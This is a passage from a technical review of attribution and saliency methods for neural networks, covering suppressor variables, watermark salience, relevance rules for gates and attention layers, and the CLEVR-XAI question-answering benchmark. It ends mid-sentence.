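A method called Pattern does give $x_2$ zero importance. It measures how each input varies with the model's output across a data set, and in the example the output equals $z$, which doesn't vary with $x_2$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that Pattern assigns exactly zero importance to the suppressor in its linear test case. Pattern needs data as well as a model, so the same weights can produce different explanations with different data. Haufe and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the same weights can cancel noise in one data set and combine independent evidence in another.

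The association property can also exclude features that help determine the answer. Suppose a photograph shows two lamps, each lit half the time independently of the other, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one is lit. Knowing the state of one lamp leaves the chance of "yes" at 50%, so neither lamp alone is associated with the answer. A method with the property would have to mark both as unimportant, although together they determine the answer completely. Haufe and colleagues list discovering unknown interactions among the hoped-for uses of explanation methods, but a method with this property could not find interactions of this kind.

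The property also concerns a feature across the whole data set, which suits medical records better than photographs. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, the gradients highlighted both the block with the digit and the block with the uninformative square pattern. Each block position contains the digit in half of the images, so the pixels in both positions are associated with the answer across the data set. Highlighting the block with the square pattern would therefore not violate the property.

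Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, avoid choosing a single definition. They separate several meanings of relevance, three of which give different results here:

| Feature | Informative alone | Adds information to the other feature | Affects the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise input $x_2$ in the model $x_1 - x_2$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| One of the two lamps, for a model that answers correctly | No | Yes | Yes |
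| One of two identical inputs that a model averages | Yes | No | Yes |

Integrated Gradients is meant to capture the last column. If the function doesn't depend on a feature anywhere along the path from the baseline, the feature's score is zero. A feature the function does depend on can also score zero, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. For example, $f(x) = x(1-x)$ rises and then falls between 0 and 1, so with a baseline of 0, an input of 1 gets a score of zero.

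Raskutti and colleagues advise against comparing methods in a benchmark unless they target the same meaning of relevance. Tests that delete highlighted features also use the meaning in the last column. In the example, setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from 1 to 6, so such a test gives a method a higher score for highlighting $x_2$, the suppressor. That is reasonable for someone asking what the function uses, but not for someone looking for evidence about $z$.

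### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The linear examples show that suppressors can receive relevance, but not how much this matters in image classifiers. In a well-known 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class, and many people took this as proof that attribution methods can reveal such shortcuts. In response, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, including Haufe and Wilming, tested what determines the relevance of a watermark (*Feature salience*, February 2026).

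Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, a translucent white logo was watermarked on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was a useful clue to the class. In the balanced version, the watermark appeared on half of each class, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random initializations.

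The networks were scored by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher dog score than it gives a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on new images with the same pattern of watermarks but only 0.79 on balanced images, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on all three versions.

The measure of relevance compares the watermark's pixels, $W$, with the whole image of $D$ pixels:

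$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W}|R_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|R_i|}$$

A value of 2 means that a pixel in this area has, on average, twice the relevance of a typical pixel. Clark and colleagues calculated it for every test image with and without the watermark, and considered five hypotheses:

- If informativeness determines relevance, the confounded networks should have the highest values. The values should also be similar with and without a visible watermark, because its absence from the usual place suggests a cat.
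- If suppression matters most, the balanced networks should have much higher values than those that never saw a watermark in training.
- If novelty matters most, only the networks that never saw a watermark should highlight it.
- If salience matters most, every network should highlight the watermark when it is there. Salience here means bright pixels or strong local contrast.
- The cause could also be something else, or a mixture.

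The attribution methods were Deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. For comparison, Clark and colleagues also treated the raw image and the output of an edge filter as saliency maps. The table shows the average RIW on watermarked images and how much of the variance in RIW two factors explain.

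| Method | RIW, confounded training | RIW, balanced training | RIW, no watermarks in training | Variance explained by a visible watermark | Variance explained by confounded versus balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
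| LRP, αβ rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51% | 0% |

When no watermark was visible, the values were all between about 1.0 and 1.2. All five methods therefore highlighted the watermark whenever it was present, whatever the network had learned about it. The results were similar when the watermark was in a random place in each image.

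Clark and colleagues conclude that salience was the main influence, but acknowledge smaller effects of informativeness and novelty. Relevance was slightly but consistently higher after confounded than after balanced training, and highest in the networks that had never seen a watermark.

### Whether highlighting the watermark was a mistake

The 2% to 3% figure understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it over images with and without watermarks together, and the large difference between those two groups accounts for most of the variance. A rough calculation from their averages and standard errors suggests that, among watermarked images alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 10% of the variance for Integrated Gradients and about 20% for the αβ rule. These effects are still modest given how much the watermark changed the networks'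 performance.

High relevance also doesn't show that a map misdescribes its network. A balanced network might use the watermark area to subtract the logo from the picture behind it, which would make the logo a suppressor. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark, so the logo influenced their outputs. Clark and colleagues had every test image with and without the watermark, and could have compared the change in relevance with the change in each network's output. They didn't report that comparison, so the study doesn't establish how much relevance the watermark should have received.

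Clark and colleagues' use of absolute values also removes information. Suppose three watermark pixels have scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for "dog" in one network, and 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 in another. The absolute values add up to 1.0 and 0.8, a small difference. With the signs, the totals are 1.0 and 0, so the watermark supports "dog" in the first network and has no overall effect in the second. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure general importance instead of importance for a particular class. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that two maps can look almost the same in absolute values even when their signed versions look completely different.

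The results also come from a narrow range of models and methods. The networks had only three convolutional layers, and the study left out Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, the two methods that did best on some of Yang and Kim's tests with pasted objects. Clark and colleagues deliberately used default settings and focused on one common kind of network. A limited search in October 2026 found no published reply or independent replication.

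Confounded and balanced networks produced very similar maps, but only the confounded ones had learned a shortcut. So even if every map was accurate for its network, a highlighted watermark doesn't show that the network uses it to tell the classes apart. This weakens the inference that many people drew from the horse and car classifier. Changing which images had the watermark and measuring performance again did reveal the shortcut.

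Clark and colleagues point out that the same bias could affect benchmarks. A method that tends to highlight bright marks will do well in any test where the correct answer is a bright mark. Zhou and colleagues included watermarks among their alterations, and Kim and colleagues used white boxes on a black background. High scores in those tests may therefore overstate how well the methods detect evidence that doesn't stand out.

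### Brightness and colour encoding

Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The photographs looked the same, and the retrained networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, the watermark reduced the relevance of its area instead of increasing it. Integrated Gradients showed the same effect for the confounded and balanced networks, and no visible shift for the others. Deconvnet and the αβ rule still gave the area more relevance when it had a watermark.

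Multiplication by the pixel value can explain the reversal. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9, a background pixel has a brightness of 0.3, and the slopes are equal. Gradient×Input gives the watermark pixel three times as much relevance as the background pixel. After inversion the values are 0.1 and 0.7, so the watermark pixel gets a seventh as much. For Integrated Gradients, inversion means that a baseline of zeros represents a white image instead of a black one, and a white logo is close to that baseline.

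The watermark is equally conspicuous under both encodings, so visual salience can't explain why the effect reversed. Clark and colleagues also conclude that raw intensity matters more than edges for most of the methods. They use "salience" for both, but the distinction matters when reading a map because a dark object can be conspicuous and still get little relevance.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of entire photographs. They stored each pixel of 30,000 animal and vehicle images as hue, lightness and saturation. For the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. For the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded images learned to rely heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 0.97 on similarly confounded images but 0.64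 on balanced ones.

For four of the five methods, the lightness values received more relevance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whichever version the network had trained on. Lightness should have gained relevance only for the confounded networks, where it was an informative clue, and in both dark and bright images. Only Deconvnet showed this expected pattern, although its maps barely change with the choice of class. Training had a weaker effect on the αβ rule, whose relevance gap between dark and bright images was wider for the confounded networks.

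Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, isolated the effect of encoding without retraining, using the constant shift described earlier. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then adjusted its biases to make an equivalent network for values from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, but Gradient×Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated Gradients did produce identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in each encoding.

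The shift doesn't have to be the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the maps, and the darkest-value baseline no longer prevented it. They could even choose what a map would show. If a pixel has the value $x$ and the slope $g$, and the desired Gradient×Input score is $s$, the required shift is

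$$m = \frac{s}{g} - x$$

For example, a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a slope of 2 needs a shift of −0.3 to get a score of 0.4. Kindermans and colleagues used this formula to make a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. They limited the shifts to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with both baselines.

Kindermans and colleagues found that PatternAttribution, which applies the idea behind Pattern to neural networks, gave the same map before and after every shift they tried. It uses how inputs vary with outputs, and adding a constant to an input doesn't change how it varies. The researchers suggest normalising the data to remove the shift, but warn that this wouldn't protect against all other transformations.

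## How attribution passes through a gate or an attention layer

When a model answers a question about an image, the question usually affects the output through multiplication. In an attention layer, it helps set the weights that multiply the patches' contents, and in some other models it sets gates that multiply whole features. Products are awkward for attribution methods because the result depends on both factors, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

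### A cue that selects one of two inputs

A model with only three inputs is enough to show the problem:

$$f = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_2$$

The cue $t$ selects which of the other two inputs the model outputs. In the beach photograph, $x_1$ could be the redness of the ball and $x_2$ the redness of the collar, with $t = 1$ for a question about the ball and $t = 0$ for a question about the collar. If all three inputs equal 1, the output is 1, and it comes from $x_1$ alone, since changing $x_2$ would not change the output.

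Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros moves all three inputs from 0 to 1 together. The slope for $x_1$ is $t$ and the slope for $x_2$ is $1 - t$, and each averages one half along the path. The slope for $t$ is $x_1 - x_2$, which is zero throughout. The method therefore assigns one half to the ball, one half to the collar and nothing to the cue. These scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. Shapley values give the same result.

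The collar receives half the attribution because the baseline $t = 0$ is itself the question about the collar. The path runs from that question to the other, and for most of the way the model's output combines the two objects.

If the baseline keeps $t$ at 1 and sets only the two image inputs to zero, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. This result is also complete, and it matches what the model used. An attribution meant to show which pixels mattered, given the question, should therefore keep the cue at the same value in the baseline and the input. Measuring what the question contributed requires varying the cue while the image stays fixed. A path that varies both the cue and the image mixes the two comparisons.

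A model turns the words of a real question into vectors called embeddings. The usual baseline for text sets these vectors to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline isn't a valid input to a text network, but say it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. In a model that also receives an image, the zero vectors may still direct attention to part of the image, and objects there can then receive relevance, as the collar did. A baseline can also hold part of the text fixed. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed every word but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

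### Two routes through an attention layer

In an attention layer, a patch can affect the output in two ways. Its value vector supplies content, and its key helps determine how much attention each patch gets. Write $s_i = q \cdot k_i$ for the match score between the query and patch $i$, leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. The output is $y = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and a small change in the inputs changes it by

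$$dy = \sum_i a_i\,dv_i + \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i}\,ds_i, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(v_i - y)$$

The first sum covers the path through the values, and the second covers the path through the attention weights. Under the softmax, raising $s_i$ raises $a_i$ at the rate $a_i(1 - a_i)$ and lowers every other weight $a_j$ at the rate $a_i a_j$. The slope of the output with respect to $s_i$ is therefore $a_i v_i - a_i \sum_j a_j v_j = a_i(v_i - y)$. More attention to a patch raises the output only if the patch's value is above the current weighted average, $y$.

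Suppose there are two patches and every vector has a single entry. The values are 1 and 3, the keys are 1 and 0, and the query is ln 3, or about 1.10. The match scores are 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and an output of 1.5.

Gradient×Input gives each patch 0.75 through its value (0.75 × 1 for patch 1 and 0.25 × 3 for patch 2). Each patch also gets a second term through the attention weights. For patch 1, the slope of the output with respect to the match score is 0.75 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.375, which is multiplied by the match score of 1.10 to give −0.41. Patch 2 has a key of 0, so its second term is 0. The totals are 0.34 for patch 1 and 0.75 for patch 2, which add up to 1.09, while the output is 1.5. The query is also an input, and its attribution of −0.41 lowers the sum to 0.68.

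Holding the attention weights constant removes the second term. Each patch then gets 0.75, and the two scores add up to 1.5.

Changing the query to −ln 3 swaps the attention weights and raises the output to 2.5. With the weights held constant in the backward pass, patch 1 now gets 0.25 and patch 2 gets 2.25. These scores still depend on the query because the forward pass uses it to compute the weights.

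The gradient through the weights can also disappear when the query has a large effect on the output. If the match score for patch 1 were 5, it would get 99.3% of the attention and the output would be about 1.01. An even split would have given 2, so the query has lowered the output by almost 1. Yet Gradient×Input gives the query only −0.07, because the softmax has saturated, as a ReLU can, and a small change to a score of 5 hardly moves the weights.

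The gradient with respect to the query is exactly zero if all the patches have the same value, whatever the attention weights are. Questions about the red ball and the red collar could direct attention to different places, but if the layer extracted only "red" from both, the gradient would attribute nothing to the query in either case.

### Dividing the credit for a product

Researchers first worked out relevance rules for products in LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time. An LSTM has gates, usually numbers between 0 and 1, that control how much of a signal enters or leaves its memory. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Leila Arras and colleagues extended LRP to these products. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) gives their rule for a product $z_g \cdot z_s$ of a gate and a signal with relevance $R$:

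$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R$$

This is the signal-take-all rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies it on the grounds that gates are meant to control the flow of information without being information themselves. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats gates the same way, as weights that change at each step, and cites earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when the gates also receive relevance.

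The table compares four rules for passing attribution through a gate, using a gate of 0.25 and a signal of 3. The product of the gate and the signal, 0.75, is patch 2's contribution in the first attention example.

| Rule | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Equal split | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Split by absolute size | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

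When a layer multiplies two factors, Gradient×Input gives the full product to each and so counts it twice. *MambaLRP* (2024) identifies this doubling in Mamba, a family of sequence models in which each block multiplies its output by a gate computed from the input. The method treats half of the product as a constant during the backward pass, which halves both scores and so splits the product equally between the two factors.

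The drawback of signal-take-all is that a gate can determine the output but receive no relevance. *RUDDER* (2018), which uses LRP to find which earlier steps led to a delayed reward, warns that a network may use its gates even though they receive no relevance, and that this may lead to inconsistencies. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) objects to the rule because the product of two branches determines the attention weights in its model of brain scans, so giving all the relevance to one branch ignores half of the mechanism. The paper instead divides the relevance between the two factors in proportion to their absolute values.

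However, a split by size depends on the scale of the factors. A gate of 2.5 and a signal of 0.3 have the same product as before, but the gate would get 0.67 of the 0.75. Limiting both factors to a fixed range reduces this problem but does not remove it.

For the three-input model, signal-take-all gives 1 to the ball and 0 to the collar and the cue, the same scores as Integrated Gradients with the cue held fixed. These scores correctly show what passed through the gate, but not what opened it.

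### Treating attention weights as constants

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, applied the same idea to transformers. They treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, which turns the attention layer into an ordinary weighted sum. For a single output, the ε rule without its small constant then gives

$$R_i = \frac{a_i v_i}{\sum_j a_j v_j}\, R$$

In an attention layer, the attention weight is the gate and the value is the signal. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, confirm that this is equivalent to signal-take-all. Instead of implementing the formula, programmers can mark the attention weights as constants and run Gradient×Input.

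Ali and colleagues wanted the attribution scores to add up to the output, and they show why Gradient×Input scores don't in an attention layer. Under a simplifying assumption, the scores sum to the output plus twice the covariance between the match scores and the contents (covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together). In the two-patch example, the output is 1.5 and the covariance is −0.41, so the attribution scores sum to 1.5 − 0.82 = 0.68. A model that learns to attend to particular content will usually have a nonzero covariance.

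Ali and colleagues found that Gradient×Input fails more seriously in LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a list of numbers to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Making all the inputs 1% larger barely changes the output, because the rescaling cancels the increase. Gradient×Input scores each input by how much its share of such a proportional increase would change the output, so the scores sum to nearly zero and almost all the relevance disappears at every LayerNorm. They correct this by also treating the scaling factor as a constant.

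Their tests suggest that the LayerNorm correction mattered more than the attention rule. Starting from an empty input, they added parts back in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The only images were handwritten digits, which they divided into irregular patches and gave to a transformer for graphs. The table shows the area under this curve, where higher is better, along with results for short movie reviews.

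| Method | Digit images | Movie reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.324 | 0.664 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.942 | 0.847 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.942 | 0.855 |
| Constant LayerNorm scaling only | 0.947 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.908 |

On the digits, the attention rule alone made no measurable difference. Gradient×Input also did well there, although the sums of its scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's outputs. The test uses only the ranking of the patches, which can be good even when the sum of their scores is meaningless. Digits on an empty background are an easy case, since most of the useful patches are the ones with ink.

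A map made with attention weights held constant shows what information the layer took from each patch, but not why it attended to that patch, because the query gets zero relevance by construction. For example, a model might be asked "What is the arrow pointing at?" about a picture that contains a drawn arrow. The arrow's pixels determine where the model should attend, but the answer describes whatever the arrow points at. If those pixels affected the answer only by steering a later layer's attention, this method would give them no relevance, even though covering the arrow could change the answer.

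Words in the question can still receive some relevance when text and image share one sequence, because each word also has a value vector. That relevance measures the content that other positions read from the word, but not the word's effect on the attention weights.

### Sending relevance back to queries and keys

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate relevance through the attention weights too. They divide the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, and they use a new rule for the softmax:

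$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

Here $R_{a_i}$ is the relevance that arrives at attention weight $i$, and $R_{s_i}$ is the part that continues to the match score. In the two-patch example with a query of ln 3, the calculation has four steps:

- The output starts with a relevance of 1.5, and the products $a_1 v_1$ and $a_2 v_2$ each receive 0.75.
- Each product gives half to its value and half to its attention weight, so all four factors get 0.375.
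- The softmax rule gives the score of patch 1 a relevance of 1.10 × (0.375 − 0.75 × 0.75) = −0.21. Patch 2 has a score of 0 and gets nothing.
- The score of patch 1 is itself a product of query and key, so each of these gets half, about −0.10.

Patch 1 ends up with 0.27, patch 2 with 0.375 and the query with −0.10, which total 0.54. The softmax absorbs the remaining 0.96. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that the softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. Earlier methods passed the full amount through the softmax. In one text example, this gave relevance scores of about 10¹⁵, compared with scores between −4 and 4 for AttnLRP.

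The next table compares the methods for both queries.

| Method | Query ln 3: patch 1, patch 2, query | Query −ln 3: patch 1, patch 2, query |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.34, 0.75, −0.41 | 0.66, 2.25, 0.41 |
| Constant weights | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.25, 2.25, 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.27, 0.38, −0.10 | 0.23, 1.13, 0.10 |

AttnLRP can give relevance to features that influenced where attention went, such as the arrow, but a pixel map adds this relevance to the relevance of the content. Patch 1's score of 0.27 combines 0.375 for the content the layer took from it and −0.10 for its effect on the attention weights, and a reader can't separate the two from the total alone. AttnLRP computes relevance for the keys and values separately, so a researcher can display them as two maps.

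The separate score for the key is negative because attending to patch 1, which has the lower value, reduced the output. Even this score doesn't explain why the layer selected patch 1. To explain the selection, one can instead use the difference between the two match scores, $q(k_1 - k_2) = 1.10$, as the target. Gradient×Input gives all of this difference to patch 1's key, which therefore scores +1.10 for the selection but −0.10 for the output. *GAMER-MRIL* takes a similar approach by making its relevance maps from the attention weights instead of the logits. In a large transformer, this requires choosing among many layers, each with several sets of attention weights.

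Another weakness of the equal split is that its result depends on the order of multiplication. Without a softmax, an attention layer would output a sum of products $q\,k_i\,v_i$. A program can compute each product as $(q\,k_i)\,v_i$ or as $q\,(k_i\,v_i)$. If it splits the relevance equally at each multiplication, the query gets a quarter in the first case and a half in the second, although the function is the same.

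### What the faithfulness tests measured

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. They replaced patches with a neutral value, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. If a map is good, the model's confidence in its prediction should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two confidence curves.

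| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to attention | 0.27 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| Constant weights with the ε rule | 2.53 |
| SHAP | 4.71 |
| Constant weights with the γ rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ rule | 6.19 |

The γ rule is a version of the ε rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and Achtibat and colleagues use it in the linear layers to reduce noise. For this classifier, most of the improvement came from outside the attention mechanism. Changing only the γ rule raised the score for constant weights from 2.53 to 6.06, while propagating relevance through the attention weights added 0.13, which is more than the reported margins of 0.02.

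The test also gives the model an image with no task cue and scores only the class it predicts, so it can't show whether a map changes correctly when the question changes. It doesn't check class sensitivity either. That is a reasonable concern for a rule that favours positive contributions, since LRP loses class sensitivity when it ignores negative ones altogether. Achtibat and colleagues note that γ needs adjustment to give accurate results on vision transformers.

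The attention rules mattered more in the language models that Achtibat and colleagues tested, where they used the ε rule for both methods. On next-word prediction with Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and constant weights scored 7.85. They also tested models that answer questions about a passage, by checking whether the most relevant word or word fragment lay in the correct answer. AttnLRP scored 94% and constant weights 91% with Flan-T5-XL, compared with 96% and 50% with Mixtral. Mixtral has additional gates that choose which parts of the network process each word, and the researchers attribute the larger gap to such components. Because a model can also use words outside the answer to find it, they treat this test as a sign of a trend and not as exact ground truth.

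A later comparison by Arras and colleagues was less favourable to AttnLRP. They used about 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two most relevant words or word fragments.

| Model | Constant weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
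| BERT base | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 69% | 88% |

AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, given that the models have similar components. AttnLRP may therefore not be the better choice for an untested model that combines images and text.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers need to attribute relevance to the positions of the inputs as well as their content. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance with the effect of removing one input at a time, which measures more directly what the model depends on. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the relevance rules to elementary operations instead of whole layers, so the same software can handle architectures with unfamiliar gates. Someone still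 has to decide how each product should divide its relevance.

### Gates that multiply whole features

A task can also act on a convolutional network by strengthening some feature maps and weakening others. Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design*, built a simple version to study goal-directed attention. They took a trained VGG16 and multiplied each of the 512 feature maps from its last convolutional stage by its own non-negative weight:

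$$\hat{z}_{uvk} = g_k\, z_{uvk}$$

Here $z_{uvk}$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $(u, v)$, and $g_k$ is its gate. All 49 positions of a feature map share the same gate. The gates don't sum to one, so they are not softmax attention weights.

Bickford Smith and colleagues trained a separate set of 512 gates for each of 2,000 tasks and left the rest of the network unchanged. Each task was to recognise images from a pair of ImageNet classes. Half of the training images for each task came from the pair and half from the other 998 classes. For comparison, they trained one general set of gates on all 1,000 classes.

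The specialised gates improved accuracy on every pair. They also varied more than the general gates, with a standard deviation of 0.39 compared with 0.23, and differed most from them on pairs that were difficult for the general network. The amount of clutter in the images had only a small effect on the improvement. Some of the gain may come from the network choosing the two classes more often, since they made up half of the training images. Difficult pairs also left more room for improvement.

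The study measured accuracy, not saliency, but the gate's effect on a saliency map follows from the formula, because the slope of the class score with respect to $z_{uvk}$ includes $g_k$ as a factor. If a feature has an activation of 4 and the slope above the gate is 0.5, its relevance under Gradient×Input is 2 with a gate of 1, 3.6 with a gate of 1.8, and 0.4 with a gate of 0.2. The slope above the gate may also change, because the later layers aren't linear. The task can therefore change the map even when the photograph and the class being explained stay the same.

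These gates depend on the task and not on the image, so attribution can treat them as constants without error. Treating attention weights as constants, however, ignores how pixels affect those weights through the keys. But a gate that applies at every position can't favour one of two places where the same features are active. If the ball and the collar activated only the same "red" feature, strengthening it would strengthen both. The network would need another feature, such as one for round shapes, to tell them apart.

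Integrated Gradients can also be applied to the gates, by holding the image fixed and moving from the general gates to the specialised ones. This gives each of the 512 features a score, and the scores add up to the change in the class score that the specialised gates caused. The scores show which features the task promoted or suppressed. Because they apply to features rather than pixels, someone still has to find out what each feature responds to.

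### Attribution to the question's words

When the cue is a question, its words can receive scores in the same way. Integrated Gradients keeps the image fixed and moves the word vectors from those of a baseline question to those of the actual question. A word's score is the sum of the attributions to the entries of its vector.

In the two-patch attention example, a baseline query of 0 gives equal weights and an output of 2. A query of ln 3 lowers the output to 1.5, for an attribution of −0.5, and −ln 3 raises it to 2.5, for an attribution of +0.5. When the query is strong enough to give patch 1 a match score of 5, the query's attribution is −0.99, compared with −0.07 under Gradient×Input. The path starts where attention is evenly spread, so it includes the part where changing the query noticeably changes the output.

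Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a text model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the scores also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The same problem can occur in a model that answers questions about pictures. It might respond to "What colour" with a common colour and give little weight to the name of the object.

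In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to look for this kind of failure in models that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. They found that the models often ignored important words, and they used the scores to alter questions so that the models got them wrong. The method doesn't depend on the design of these models, which are now old.

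A low score for a word doesn't prove that the model ignored it. In the three-input model, the cue determines which object the model reports, but its score is zero because both objects are equally red. If the ball's redness were 3 and the collar's were 1, moving the cue from 0 to 1 with the image fixed would raise the output from 1 to 3, giving the cue a score of 2. A test of whether a model uses the word "ball" should therefore use a picture in which the ball and the other objects have different correct answers.

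Word scores also don't show how the question affects which parts of the image the model relies on. To find this, one can make a pixel map for each question, keeping the question fixed in the baseline, and subtract one map from the other. In the original example, where everything equals 1, the scores for the ball and the collar are (1, 0) under the ball question and (0, 1) under the collar question. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (1, −1), which shows that changing the question moved the model's reliance from the collar to the ball, even though the output stayed the same and the cue's score was zero.

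## A test with questions: same image, different relevant object

Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image, tests task dependence directly. The relevant object depends on the question, while the image and the trained weights stay fixed, so a saliency map that was the same for every question would be wrong for at least some of them.

Changing the question also changes the values in the network's hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, so different questions should produce different saliency maps. Choosing another class leaves those values unchanged, which is why Arras, Osman and Samek, in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), find it unsurprising that maps for different classes look alike.

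Scenes with several objects also prevent a method from scoring well by always marking the centre of the image. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) points out that such a method would look accurate on ImageNet, because most objects in its photographs are near the centre.

### How CLEVR-XAI identifies the relevant object

Arras, Osman and Samek based their test on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes for testing whether models can reason about images. They made 10,000 new scenes, each with 3 to 10 balls, blocks and cylinders placed at random on a plain grey floor. To find each object's exact pixels, they rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in a different flat colour.

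Every question comes with a small program, such as one that selects the cyan objects and then returns their material. Running the program on a description of the scene gives the correct answer and identifies the objects involved, so the ground-truth masks don't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular image.

The 39,761 simple questions ask for the colour, shape, size or material of one object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The mask covers that object, which takes up 2.6% of the image on average.

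The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations, and several objects can be relevant. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the cube and the objects to its left matter, and so might any other grey objects that the program selected along the way. Arras, Osman and Samek made three masks to cover these possibilities. The narrowest contains only objects that the program has to identify uniquely, here the cube. The next adds the last non-empty set of objects that the program found, and the broadest includes every object that any step returned.

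The test used a Relation Network, a design from 2017. Four convolutional layers process the scene, and an LSTM turns the question into a vector. The network appends this vector to the features from each pair of positions in the last feature maps and passes the result through four fully connected layers. It adds up the outputs for all pairs, and three more layers turn the sum into scores for 28 possible answers. The question only affects the layers after the convolutional ones, so the convolutional features of a scene are the same for every question.

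This network answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. The evaluation used only correct answers, because a wrong answer can be based on the wrong object. In one scene, the network gave the colour of a yellow rubber ball as brown, and every method's map assigned almost no relevance to the ball. The network had apparently based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead, so the maps may have been right even though they scored zero.

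### Two ways to score a map

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total relevance that lies inside the mask $M$:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask has $K$ pixels, it is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask:

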